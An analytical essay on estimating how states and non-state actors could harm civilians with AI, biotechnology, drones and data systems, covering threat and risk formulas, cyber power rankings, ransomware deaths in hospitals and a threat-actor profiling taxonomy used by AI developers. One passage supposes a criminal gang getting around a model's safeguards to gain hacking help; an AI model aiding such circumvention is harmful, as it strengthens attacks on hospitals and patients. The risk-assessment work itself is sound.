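# Assessing the capacity of states and non-state actors to harm civilians with combined emerging technologies

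## What it means to assess an actor's capacity to harm civilians

Assessing an actor's capacity to harm civilians means estimating what a state, armed group, criminal organisation or individual could do to non-combatants. Governments, armed forces and aid organisations need such estimates to decide what to guard against, and AI developers now have reason to make them before releasing a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that governments mostly handled global dangers separately for some seventy years. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each had their own specialists and treaties. AI, biotechnology, drones and large data systems fit that arrangement badly because they are largely commercial products with civilian uses, and one actor can hold several of them at once.

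### Capability, capacity, intent and threat

An actor's capacity is what it could do with all its capabilities, organisation and resources together. A capability is something that one technology or resource lets an actor do. For example, a locksmith may be able to open any front door in a street, but emptying every house in one night would also take a van, helpers who keep quiet, some undisturbed hours and a buyer for the goods. A locksmith working alone therefore has much less capacity than the skill with locks suggests. A threat requires the same actor to have both capacity and intent, which is the willingness to cause a given kind of harm. Almost all locksmiths lack intent, while a tenant with a grudge against the landlord may have intent but no idea how a lock works, so neither is much of a threat.

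The gap between capability and capacity is easy to overlook when the capability is an impressive new machine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses six attributes to describe people who might misuse AI models. Technical sophistication is only one of them, and the others include prior knowledge of the field and operational infrastructure.

Security analysts compress all this into a formula, which the Federation of American Scientists sets out as follows:

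Threat = intent × capability

The Federation counts data, computing power, talent and the ability to fit a tool into an operation as part of capability, so its term comes close to what capacity means above. Multiplying capability by intent matters more than the exact scores, because the threat is zero if either factor is zero. If analysts added the two, a high score on one could make up for the absence of the other. Suppose, with invented scores between 0 and 1, that the locksmith has a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.01, which gives a threat of 0.009. The tenant, with a capability of 0.1 and an intent of 0.9, poses a threat of 0.09, which is ten times as high but still low.

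New technology has made intent harder to judge. Bajema (2018), in *WMD in the Digital Age*, a US National Defense University paper on weapons of mass destruction, points out that governments used to infer intent from capability. Under certain conditions, they could infer hostile intent if an unauthorised group held dangerous pathogens or could produce weapons-usable nuclear material. They cannot infer it from a gene-editing kit, because the same kit can be used to cure a disease or worsen one. This is a good reason to estimate capacity and intent separately, and to avoid treating capacity alone as a measure of danger, since that would class many hospitals, farmers and hobbyists as dangerous. Capability has also become harder to observe. The Federation of American Scientists notes that outsiders can rarely inspect a state's or a firm's AI systems, and that some owners exaggerate what their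 systems can do while others hide it.

### From threat to risk

A threat does harm only where it meets something it can damage. The fuller formula, a familiar one in US intelligence and homeland security work, adds the two missing pieces:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Vulnerability is a weakness in the people, services or defences exposed to the threat, such as an old lock or a hospital with a single power line. Consequence is the harm that follows if the attack or abuse succeeds. In the tenant example, if the threat score of 0.09 is the chance of an attempt, the door gives way half the time and the flat holds goods worth £2,000, then the risk is 0.09 × 0.5 × £2,000, or £90. A better lock that gives way one time in ten lowers the risk to £18, while the threat score stays at 0.09.

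The formula is mainly useful for finding the factor that is easiest to change. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of polio vaccination, which sharply reduced people's vulnerability and the effective threat even though the virus survived. In the Cold War, hotlines and early-warning protocols made it less likely that one side would misread the other, and later treaties such as New START limited the possible consequences by capping arsenals. By contrast, the consequences of NotPetya, malicious software that spread by itself from network to network, extended far beyond its original target. The Federation calls both formulas heuristics and warns that the second is "not a literal equation", partly because attackers adapt to defences and the factors then change together.

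### What counts as harm to civilians

The consequence term needs a unit, usually deaths, or deaths and injuries. Investigators can count these, and nobody disputes that they matter, but they leave out most of what war does to civilians. *Toward a Shared Understanding of Civilian Harm*, by the aid alliance InterAction, gives the example of Yemen. In 2018 the United Nations estimated that violence had directly killed around 6,800 civilians there. Estimates of all civilian deaths resulting from the conflict exceed 200,000, and InterAction traces much of the suffering to damaged health facilities, energy and water services, and markets. It gives no date for the larger figure, so the ratio of about thirty to one is rough, but the gap is too wide for a difference in dates to explain most of it. Orr, writing for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, describes how indirect deaths have far exceeded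 direct ones across recent conflicts.

*Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* (Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, 2025) explains the distinction between direct and indirect effects that underlies those numbers. Direct effects are the immediate deaths, injuries and destruction caused by blast and fragments. Indirect effects, also called reverberating effects, result from the direct ones and include displacement, lasting trauma, and the loss of health care, schooling, water and electricity. A 2022 international political declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities, which 88 states had endorsed by October 2025, commits its signatories to collect data on both.

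Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *Strengthening the protection of civilian infrastructure in armed conflict*, describes how a strike on a water plant exposes people to infectious disease, which sends more patients to hospitals already overwhelmed by the fighting. A strike on a power plant cuts off households and may also disrupt health care, transport and communications. Such damage affects many more people than were near the explosion, and over time it can kill far more than the explosion did.

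Some official definitions of civilian harm are still narrow. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, criticises the US Defense Department's definition because its mandatory part covers only what the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to weigh before an attack: civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. *On Civilian Harm* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, uses a much wider working definition, which InterAction reports as covering negative effects on personal or community wellbeing from the use of force in hostilities, including mental trauma and lost livelihoods.

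Even that definition is too narrow for some of these technologies, because it depends on hostilities. A government that uses linked databases to pick out members of a minority for detention can ruin thousands of lives in peacetime. A usable definition therefore has to include death, injury, loss of essential services, displacement and persecution suffered by non-combatants. This broader definition makes assessments less precise. It is hard to say how many cholera deaths a single strike on a pumping station caused, and Morais Figueiredo concedes that some damage to the social fabric of communities is not easy to measure. But an assessor who counts only deaths for that reason will get a neater figure that leaves out the other harms.

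In *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, Rickli and Vllasi (2025) object to setting the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 100 million deaths, and ask whether 99 million would then fall short. They prefer to ask which functions a society needs to survive or work properly, and whether an event would destroy or disrupt them. They also measure severity by how many people a disaster would affect, how badly, and how probable it is. The question about vital functions applies to smaller disasters too. A town that loses clean water for a year has lost a vital function, regardless of how many people died on the first day.

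### The technologies and the terms for measuring them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human thought. The strongest general-purpose systems can search and summarise large amounts of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific material, produce realistic synthetic images and speech, and plan the steps towards a goal that a person sets. The Federation of American Scientists argues that these systems mainly add speed, scale and personalisation to attacks.

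*Governing the AI–biotech convergence* defines biotechnology as the deliberate manipulation of biological systems, organisms and processes to develop new products in fields such as medicine, farming and industry. Synthetic biology, the branch that redesigns living organisms or builds new ones, helped deliver the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in record time. Someone who wants to threaten public health can use the same knowledge.

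A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Forces use small, short-range drones near a front line. These often send live video to an operator, and software may do part of the flying. Many began as consumer goods, and the jihadist group ISIS turned shop-bought models into weapons.

A data system links databases, sensors and software so that its owner can identify, track or select people. An article in the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018) describes government-sponsored databases of faces, genomes, and financial and personal information, which their builders meant to connect to credit ratings, jobs and rankings of citizens' loyalty.

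Assessing an actor's capacity requires a few more terms. Uplift is the improvement a tool brings over what the actor could do without it. An electric lock pick would give a novice a lot of uplift but a locksmith hardly any, so uplift depends on both the tool and the user. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly pass on in writing, such as the feel of a lock about to turn. Bajema found that digital tools and filmed demonstrations were lowering the barrier posed by tacit knowledge much faster in some fields than in others. A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the whole effort, however strong the rest is. If burglars have no van, for example, another helper is no use. An indicator is an observable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. For example, lock pick sales might be used to estimate the number of burglars. A composite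 index combines several weighted indicators into one score. Published rankings of national cyber power usually take this form.

### How the idea of convergence developed

Convergence is the claim that these technologies matter most in combination. Bajema placed it between two other trends, digitization and democratization. Digitization turns physical things into data, so that people can send a drone design or a genome anywhere in the world as a file. Democratization is the spread of advanced tools from governments and large companies to start-ups, hobbyists and individuals. Bajema admitted that there was "no real consensus" on what convergence meant. Some technologists use the word for the combination of several technologies in one product, such as the smartphone, and say this has happened for centuries. Others mean that whole fields merge and come to share a base of knowledge, as in nanotechnology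 or synthetic biology. An assessment should use a stricter and more practical definition, in which technologies converge when their joint use allows something that none of them allows alone.

Bajema's best example is a modest one about how smartphones made affordable drones possible. Phone makers needed tiny, cheap motion sensors and positioning chips, and with more than 2.5 billion smartphones in use, they could buy enough of them to bring the price down. Drones could then use the same parts. Analysts who watched only the aircraft industry would have missed this, so Bajema advises them to look for the enablers of enablers. The paper's larger claims had less evidence, and Bajema acknowledged that there were few direct links at the time between emerging technologies and weapons of mass destruction.

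Others were reaching similar conclusions. *BIO PLUS X* (2019), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), focused on biology and found that advances there often interact with other new technologies or depend on them. Pauwels (2019), in *The new geopolitics of converging risks*, written for the United Nations University, focused on AI combined with biotechnology, cyber tools, robotics, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and software that reads emotions. Pauwels also stressed how widely these combinations were spreading among states and non-state actors, and proposed a UN-led observatory to work through scenarios before they happened. The *UN Chronicle* article had made much the same case in December 2018, and it covered surveillance and social control as much as weapons, which brings in harms that an inventory of weapons would miss. Both UN texts already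 used the term "AI convergence". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* applies it to a narrower idea, AI amplifying the dangers of other technologies, and criticises policy thinkers for traditionally studying each technology in isolation.

In *A Critical Juncture*, Vestergaard (2025) classed AI, additive manufacturing and quantum technologies as enabling, because they speed up activity in every other field, and synthetic biology as generative, because it creates new biological systems and functions. The distinction is useful to an assessor because the harm an enabling technology can do depends on what else the actor has. Yet Vestergaard's own survey mostly treats the technologies one at a time, which suggests that the habit of assessing them separately is hard to break. In July 2025 Vestergaard also thought that AI agents able to set and pursue goals might be a decade away, but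 ten months later the Federation of American Scientists was describing early agents that already existed.

Security services traditionally listed hostile actors, usually states, and assessed each one's capabilities and intentions. Rickli and Vllasi argue that the list has grown too long and too varied for this, and that analysts should study risks instead, including those that no enemy creates. A faulty software update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost large American companies over $5.4 billion, and studying actors' intentions would not have predicted it. Rickli and Vllasi also recall that the attackers of September 11, 2001 caused global disruption with rudimentary technology. Both cases are reasons not to rank actors by their equipment. Actors still matter, however, because someone has to carry out a deliberate attack, and what they can organise limits the harm they can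 do. It seems more sensible to keep the actor's profile as one input to an estimate of risk than to drop it.

Sources differ on how much combining technologies adds to an actor's capacity to harm civilians. The Federation of American Scientists holds that AI mostly multiplies existing tools of coercion and rarely introduces a wholly new form of violence. If that is all AI does, an assessor could score drones, biology and data systems separately and raise each score to account for AI. Bajema expects unforeseen combinations to multiply impact in ways that separate scores would not reveal. If so, this method would fail, because two actors with identical scores could differ greatly in what they can do if only one has made the technologies work together.

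An assessor studying a combination of technologies has to work out which parts depend on each other and which one is the bottleneck. Because the outcome being assessed is harm to civilians, the assessor also has to consider how vulnerable those civilians are. A group with a few cheap drones near a city with one water plant may deserve more concern than a far better equipped actor whose likely victims have shelters, spare power and working hospitals.

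## How cyber power rankings work and what they leave out

Most published scores of what actors can do with new technology are cyber rankings, which order countries by how well each can use computers and networks for its own ends. Because of how researchers build them, these rankings do not measure which countries pose the greatest danger to civilians.

One of the most detailed cyber power rankings is the National Cyber Power Index, from Harvard University's Belfer Center. *Reconceptualizing Cyber Power*, the center's primer for the index, defines cyber power as "a country's ability to pursue its objectives using cyber means". The definition was a response to loose use of the label "cyber superpower", which bodies such as the World Economic Forum had given to China, Israel, Russia, the UK and the US without saying what qualified them.

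### From indicator to rank in the Belfer index

*National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) assesses 30 countries on seven national objectives: monitoring domestic groups, defending national networks, controlling information, gathering foreign intelligence, growing the technology industry, destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure, and shaping international rules and technical standards. The team identified most of these objectives by studying a database of state-sponsored operations kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Only one of the seven concerns destruction, because the team wanted to correct the common view that cyber power means attacking things.

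Every country receives a capability score and an intent score for each objective. Capability depends on 27 indicators, such as the number of people in military cyber jobs, the share of computers infected with malicious software, and the number of leading technology firms based in the country. These come in different units, so the team rescales each one:

Scaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

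The lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Where a high figure is a bad sign, as with infected computers, the team reverses the scale. It then averages the scaled indicators for an objective, multiplies the average by the country's intent, and adds up the results:

Cyber power = the sum, over all objectives, of capability × intent

In an invented example, three countries have cyber forces of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 people, which scale to 0, 0.5 and 1. If the middle country averages 0.6 across all its indicators for destruction and its intent score is 0.5, multiplying the two adds 0.3 to its total. The method is sensitive to extreme values. If the largest force had 41,000 people, the middle country's scaled value would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, even though its own force was the same size. Voo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and compared their results with those from another scaling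 method.

The intent score is based on 32 indicators, many of them yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's armed forces acknowledge having a destructive cyber capability. For most objectives, half the intent score depends on recorded attacks. A country gets full marks for that half if one operation since 2015 has been publicly attributed to it, on the reasoning that a country caught once has probably done the same thing at other times. The number of such operations also counts towards capability. A series of attacks can therefore raise both intent and capability, so the two scores are less independent than multiplying them would imply.

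In 2020, for example, Russia ranked third for destroying or disabling infrastructure, based on its capability score multiplied by its intent score. The indicators for this objective include the age of a country's cyber command, scored from 0 for no command to 4 for one more than five years old, the state of its military cyber doctrine, and its record of attacks. Russia had an established command, a detailed doctrine and a long list of disruptive operations, and it came first for capability. It came fifth for intent, behind the UK, the US, Israel and Spain. The same method gives the ranks below for the other objectives, out of the 29 countries in the published charts, which omit North Korea.

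| Objective | Capability rank | Intent rank | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring domestic groups | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Defending national networks | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Controlling information | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gathering foreign intelligence | 21 | 6 | 10 |
| Growing the technology industry | 26 | 10 | 26 |
| Destroying or disabling infrastructure | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Shaping rules and standards | 13 | 14 | 15 |

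Across all seven objectives, Russia ranked tenth for capability, fourth for intent, with a score of 71 out of 100, and fourth overall. Its scores on individual objectives are much more useful than its overall rank for assessing the threat to power stations or dissidents. The overall rank also reflects Russia's weak technology industry and middling record on standards committees, neither of which makes a blackout less likely. Because all seven objectives count equally, a country with perfect scores for destruction and zero for everything else would get only one seventh of the maximum. This weighting lowered Iran's overall score in 2020, because Iran had pursued some objectives aggressively but scored near the bottom for norms, defence and commerce.

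*National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) added an eighth objective, amassing and protecting wealth, and used 29 capability indicators. Russia rose to third. Vietnam rose from 20th to eighth because its intent ranking went from 16th to third, while its capability held steady. South Korea rose from 16th to seventh for much the same reason. Voo and colleagues warn that these changes are relative and mostly reflect newly available public information about other states. The table therefore doesn't show that Vietnam became far more dangerous in two years.

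The public information is also incomplete. The team kept an indicator only if it had data for at least 21 of the 30 countries, and estimated the missing values. In the 2022 edition, it estimated the size of military cyber forces for nine states, including India, Ukraine and North Korea. Because the index relies on public information, it scores secretive states too low. Israel ranked 11th in 2020 and 19th in 2022, and Voo and colleagues call its low capability score an anomaly because much of its programme is covert. The index also doesn't distinguish crude attacks from sophisticated ones, because open sources rarely reveal the difference.

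### Expert judgement in place of a formula

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, relies on expert judgement instead. Its *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) covers 15 states in seven categories:

- the state's published strategy and military doctrine
- who directs and commands its cyber operations
- how well it gathers intelligence through computer networks
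- how much it gains from digital technology, and how far it relies on it
- how well it protects its networks and recovers from attacks
- its influence over international decisions about cyberspace
- its ability to attack

Analysts describe each state under these headings, then place it in one of three tiers. A first-tier state has world-leading strengths in every category, a second-tier state has them in some, and a third-tier state has strengths or potential strengths but also significant weaknesses.

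The chapter on the UK illustrates the reasoning. IISS credits the country with a strong intelligence agency, a well-regarded national centre for cyber security, and offensive capabilities that it has used since at least the early 2000s. The evidence includes official strategies, parliamentary reports and documents leaked by Edward Snowden. But the UK is short of skilled workers and cannot match American or Chinese spending. It also depends on foreign equipment. The Chinese company Huawei, for example, supplied more than 30% of the mobile network equipment at one British operator. The digital economy, which made up just over 55% of Britain's national income in 2018, brought large benefits but also gave attackers more to disrupt.

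IISS put the UK in the second tier with Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel and Russia. The US was alone in the first, and Iran and North Korea were in the third. Israel's placement is more plausible than in the Belfer index, because analysts can allow for what a state hides. But a state's tier has little to do with its ability to hurt people. According to a summary by the American Military University, IISS concluded that Russia could join the US only if it substantially improved its own cyber security and won more of the global digital market, neither of which has to do with attack, and probably also developed better offensive military tools.

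OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power*, a commentary by the former intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello, criticises IISS for not stating its assumptions at the outset. A reader cannot tell, for example, how heavily the analysts relied on governments' accusations against each other. Iasiello thinks the only real measure of cyber power is the damage done by operations that investigators have traced to a state, but he concedes that this misses whatever a state has held back. His test comes closer to measuring harm, though he would count material, informational and operational damage and does not mention injuries.

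A second IISS volume brought the total to 25 countries. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *IISS the impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine* lists some of its findings: Germany and the Netherlands are among the world leaders, while Brazil, South Africa and Nigeria face few external threats and put more effort into digitalising their economies than into cyber intelligence. Naicker (2024), in *Redefining state influence in cyberspace*, reported that IISS had since released a trial version of a Cyber Power Matrix, with a full launch planned for 2025. Like the two volumes, the matrix is about states, covering how governments and their allies have shaped cyberspace over two decades.

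Belfer's latest cyber index appears to be the 2022 edition, but the centre has extended the approach to other technologies. *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) compares 25 countries in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. Users can change the inputs with sliders, which is a sensible way to show that a ranking depends on somebody's choices. Of these tools, it comes closest to assessing converging technologies, although it measures national power and drones are not among its five sectors.

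Other rankings measure preparedness. SecureWorld's *Top Countries in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the National Cyber Security Index, which applies 49 indicators to more than 100 countries and focuses on preventing and responding to attacks. A country's rank can depend heavily on what is measured. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, ranked Lithuania fourth in the world in its 2018 index of commitment to cyber security, but Belfer's 2020 chart placed it third from the bottom.

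### Frameworks that describe attacks

Companies and agencies that defend networks use two well-known frameworks to work out what an intruder is likely to do next. They seldom need to know which country is most powerful.

Researchers at the American defence company Lockheed Martin published the Cyber Kill Chain in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponisation (preparing a tool), delivery (getting the tool to the target), exploitation (using a weakness to run it), installation (securing a lasting foothold), command and control (controlling the tool from a distance), and actions on objectives (doing what the intrusion was for). The intruder has to complete every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. This makes the model useful for finding bottlenecks. For example, a group with excellent tools has very little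 capacity against a target if it cannot get them past the target's email filter.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a much larger public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Its tactics are an intruder's immediate aims, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and under each tactic it lists the techniques that real intruders have used to pursue that aim. ATT&CK does not assume a fixed order of steps. It also lists the techniques that researchers have seen named groups use, and these groups can be criminal gangs or state intelligence units.

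Both frameworks therefore cover actors that the national rankings ignore, and they rely on what intruders do instead of on patents or published strategies. But neither scores harm. The last stage of the Kill Chain and ATT&CK's "impact" tactic describe what happens to data and systems. They cover the encryption of a server, for instance, but not whether it held holiday photographs or blood test results. ATT&CK also describes only observed behaviour, so an actor's absence from it is weak evidence that the actor is harmless.

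### Actors and harms outside the rankings

The Belfer index deliberately leaves out non-state actors. The Belfer Center explains in its primer that it wants to show what cyber capability contributes to national power, and it mentions the view that hackers and companies are "passive intellectual capital" for the state to harness. Voo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They think Google, Facebook, Baidu or Huawei might rank as highly as some countries near the top, and they note that investigators have blamed mercenaries and other non-state groups for several devastating attacks.

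The omission matters most for amassing wealth, the objective that the 2022 edition added. Its capability score counts attacks for financial gain in public databases. Only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored. Russia scored nothing, although several well-known ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, reportedly operate from there. Voo and colleagues call Russia's absence an anomaly and explain that they did not score the close relationship between the state and criminal groups. Yet criminals carried out two of the large attacks that they use to introduce their subject, on the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline and the meat company JBS. Neither group appears in the table, so an assessor using it to identify who might next cut off a region's petrol would miss them.

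The more cyber tools favour weak actors, the more the exclusion matters. OODA Loop says any state, group or individual can now project power, because attackers can buy ransomware ready-made. The Belfer Center agrees that entry is cheap but thinks the overall trend has favoured already powerful players. Both could be right, because few groups have the organisation to run a years-long campaign against many well-defended networks, but closing one badly defended hospital doesn't require it.

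The index also does not evaluate how a country uses its power, as the foreword to the 2022 edition states. In 2020, the US ranked first for intent to control information, largely because its agencies had disrupted ISIS recruitment. China and Russia ranked second and third, largely because of disinformation campaigns. Less internet freedom likewise raises a country's capability score, because a government that restricts the internet can probably monitor its citizens well. This is a reasonable way to measure surveillance power, but the total score combines points for watching dissidents with points for protecting the public from fraud, and a reader who sees only the total cannot separate them.

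Even the indicator for high-impact attacks does not count injuries. It includes state-sponsored attacks only if they hit a government agency or a defence or high-technology company, or are economic crimes with losses of more than a million dollars. A cyberattack that delayed a hundred cancer operations at a small private hospital could therefore go uncounted.

These omissions can be defended on the grounds that the Belfer team set out to broaden a debate about national power, not to count casualties. A stronger defence is that a wider ranking might be less meaningful, even if it looked more relevant. The team drew on more than 1,000 existing sources, offers its dataset to other researchers, and found that weighting all the capability indicators equally did not substantially change the ranking. Anyone who added armed groups, drones and biotechnology would have to work with fewer and worse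 figures.

The first part of the reply is right. The second is right about the best data, but less so about the rest. Voo and colleagues say they have low confidence in their counts of military cyber staff, and they gave New Zealand the same score as Australia for computer infections. Their ranking also rises with income per head. That is expected in a measure of national power, but it would be a flaw in a measure of danger, since a poor and isolated group can still do great damage. The most sensible way to use the index in a wider assessment is to take the destruction and surveillance scores on their own and ignore the total. Voo and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to look at capability and intent separately.

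### The case for keeping cyber central

Cyber capability still belongs near the centre of an assessment of harm to civilians, and the best reason is what attacks have done to hospitals. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through computers around the world and disrupted at least a third of the hospital and other health trusts in England. The UK's National Audit Office reported that the health service had identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at more than 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care. The health service was not the specific target. The British and American governments blamed North Korea, which came 14th in the Belfer index five years later.

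Such attacks also kill patients. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with claims to Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Hospitals treated 17 to 25% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Normally, about three in every hundred Medicare patients in hospital die there. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about four in every hundred died. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients. They had to infer this statistically because death certificates don't list ransomware as a cause, and the estimate leaves out most younger patients. The cyber rankings lack figures like this, which link attacks to their effects on people.

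Cyberattacks continue, including one reported by The Cyber Express that forced the University of Mississippi Medical Center to close clinics and cancel surgery. Lawyers have also begun to take them more seriously. According to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court launched a policy on cyber-enabled crimes in December 2025.

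Some evidence points the other way. A few dozen deaths in six years is a small toll beside the thousands of civilians killed directly by violence in Yemen. OODA Loop wrote in its criticism of the IISS tiers that no cyberattack had yet caused a catastrophe with substantial loss of life. In the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Voo and colleagues cited reports that cyberattacks had accompanied military ones on a smaller scale than many people expected. Russia could use missiles instead, which work whether or not the target's software is up to date.

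That record comes from a time when breaking into a well-defended network took scarce human experts, and AI has been changing this. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws to break into systems, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

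The jump in exploitation matters because a published flaw stays dangerous until people patch it. WannaCry used a public flaw that Microsoft had patched for most of the affected systems about two months earlier, but many health trusts had not installed the patch. If AI shortens the time between the announcement of a flaw and a working attack, institutions that are slow to install patches, such as hospitals, will be exposed more often, whoever the attacker is. Defenders can use the same models to find and patch weaknesses, which was the point of Anthropic's restricted release, but institutions will still be exposed until they install the patches.

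National rankings would be slow to reflect such a change. Their indicators include military staff, patents and technology exports, and none of these changes when a gang of six people gains access to a better model. Access can change quickly. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The gang's capabilities would then depend partly on whether it could get around the safeguards or find an unrestricted model nearly as good. It would still have to choose a victim, stay hidden and collect the money. The number of patients it harmed would depend heavily on how long the hospital could manage with paper records.

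## Describing the actor: skills, organisation, money, time and intent

National rankings cannot describe a small gang or a single unit inside a ministry, so an assessor needs another way to record an actor's resources. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, offers one. Zhang wrote it mainly for companies that let anyone download their AI models. These companies cannot recall a model or monitor its use once it is released, so they have to consider possible attackers beforehand.

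### Six attributes and their tiers

Zhang describes an actor by six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers, for a total of 29 tiers. The attributes are themes that recur in earlier studies of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Zhang based the tiers partly on theory and partly on records of past attacks.

Technical sophistication refers specifically to skill with AI models. Actors in the lowest tier type requests into an ordinary chatbot. The tiers above cover those who run a model on their own computers, those who build software around models, and those who can retrain a model to change its behaviour. Actors in the top tier make breakthroughs. Zhang adapted this scale from one that security firms use to exchange information about hackers.

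Prior domain knowledge is what the actor knows about the harmful field without help from AI. Its tiers run from ignorance to mastery and are based on research into tacit knowledge, so someone with years of theory but no practice would struggle to reach the top two tiers.

Organisational capacity depends on size and structure. The lowest tier is one person working alone or a handful of people who share all the work. The middle tiers are groups of roughly four to twelve with an informal leader, groups of up to thirty with defined roles, and organisations of up to a hundred with a central command. The top tier is organisations with more than a hundred members and formal ways of keeping knowledge when people leave. The middle tiers are based on a study of 254 cases from a database of terrorism between 1970 and 2007.

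Operational infrastructure covers the buildings, equipment and computers that an actor can already use. It has four tiers: things anyone can get, restricted facilities that belong to someone else, facilities the actor controls, and large permanent ones. Financial capacity is what the actor could still buy. Zhang set the boundaries between its tiers at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, based on what past attacks had cost. Nearly all of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars.

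Time horizon is how long an actor keeps working towards an attack, including preparation, and its tiers range from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang used 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. A quarter took 20 days or less to plan, and another quarter took more than 285 days. For cyberattacks, Zhang used the time intruders spend inside a network before anyone notices, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that this measures a different phase. An intruder discovered after two weeks may have spent months preparing.

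The result is a profile with no total score, because describing two very different actors as "moderately capable" would hide what each one lacks. Zhang also warns against judging the risk from any single tier. The table below profiles two invented actors. The first is a group of seven former militia members, one of them a good programmer. The second is an interior ministry unit building a data system to find members of a religious minority.

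| Attribute | Small group | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 3 of 5: builds software around AI models | 2 of 5: runs a downloaded model on its own servers |
| Prior domain knowledge | 2 of 5: can follow instructions | 4 of 5: employs experienced investigators |
| Organisational capacity | 2 of 5: seven people, informal leader | 5 of 5: 400 staff, with training and archives |
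| Operational infrastructure | 1 of 4: rented house, consumer equipment | 4 of 4: data centres and national records |
| Financial capacity | 2 of 5: $30,000 | 5 of 5: $60 million |
| Time horizon | 4 of 5: four months | 5 of 5: several years |

The small group is more skilled with AI than the ministry, but it lacks almost everything else. It could learn a good deal from a more capable model, though it would still have only seven members and a rented house. The ministry already has the staff and records to use a new model, and its weakest attribute, skill with AI, would matter less if the model were much easier to run. Releasing such a model could therefore add more to the state's capacity to persecute people than to the small group's capacity to attack them.

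The taxonomy needs some changes before an assessor can use it for converging technologies. Zhang designed it for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so it fits surveillance less well. Its only technical attribute covers AI, so an actor that also uses drones or biotechnology needs a separate line for its skill with each. The top tiers are also very broad. The ministry unit would get the same organisational tier with 40,000 staff as with 400, so the taxonomy distinguishes between small groups much better than between states. Zhang calls the highest financial tier preliminary because there is little evidence about expensive operations.

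Assigning the tiers also takes judgement. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. Zhang places this researcher in the second tier for technical sophistication, although the description seems to fit the lowest. Zhang checked the taxonomy against 13 published criteria, but none involved comparing how several people profile the same actor. That test would be worthwhile before anyone relied on small differences between profiles.

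### How AI developers describe attackers

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, which explains what the company will do if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. Zhang collected every description of an attacker who would use weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks from the frameworks that twelve developers had published by April 21, 2026.

Companies' descriptions of attackers varied widely. The AI company Magic described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and $1 million for computing, which covers three of the six attributes. Other companies wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining those terms. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia gave no explicit description of an attacker in either field. Several companies also said that their tests should be realistic, which is hard to check without knowing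 whom the tests are meant to represent.

Newer frameworks are only somewhat clearer. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The July version (2026) refers to a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned PhDs at leading universities. This is an improvement, but it omits how long the team would work and what facilities it would have.

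OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* specifies different actors for different thresholds. Its biological and chemical thresholds consider help to novices with a basic technical background and, at a higher tier, help to experts. One of its cyber tiers concerns small organisations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its threshold for weapons of mass destruction on help to "low to medium resourced actors", without giving a budget, and its cyber threshold specifies no actor.

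Differences in skill and time affect what a test result means. Suppose one company tests a model with first-year students for an afternoon, and another tests the same model with experienced biologists for a month. They could reach opposite conclusions about how much the model helps, and both could be right about the people they tested. An outsider who reads only that the model "provides little help" would not know which actors it might still help.

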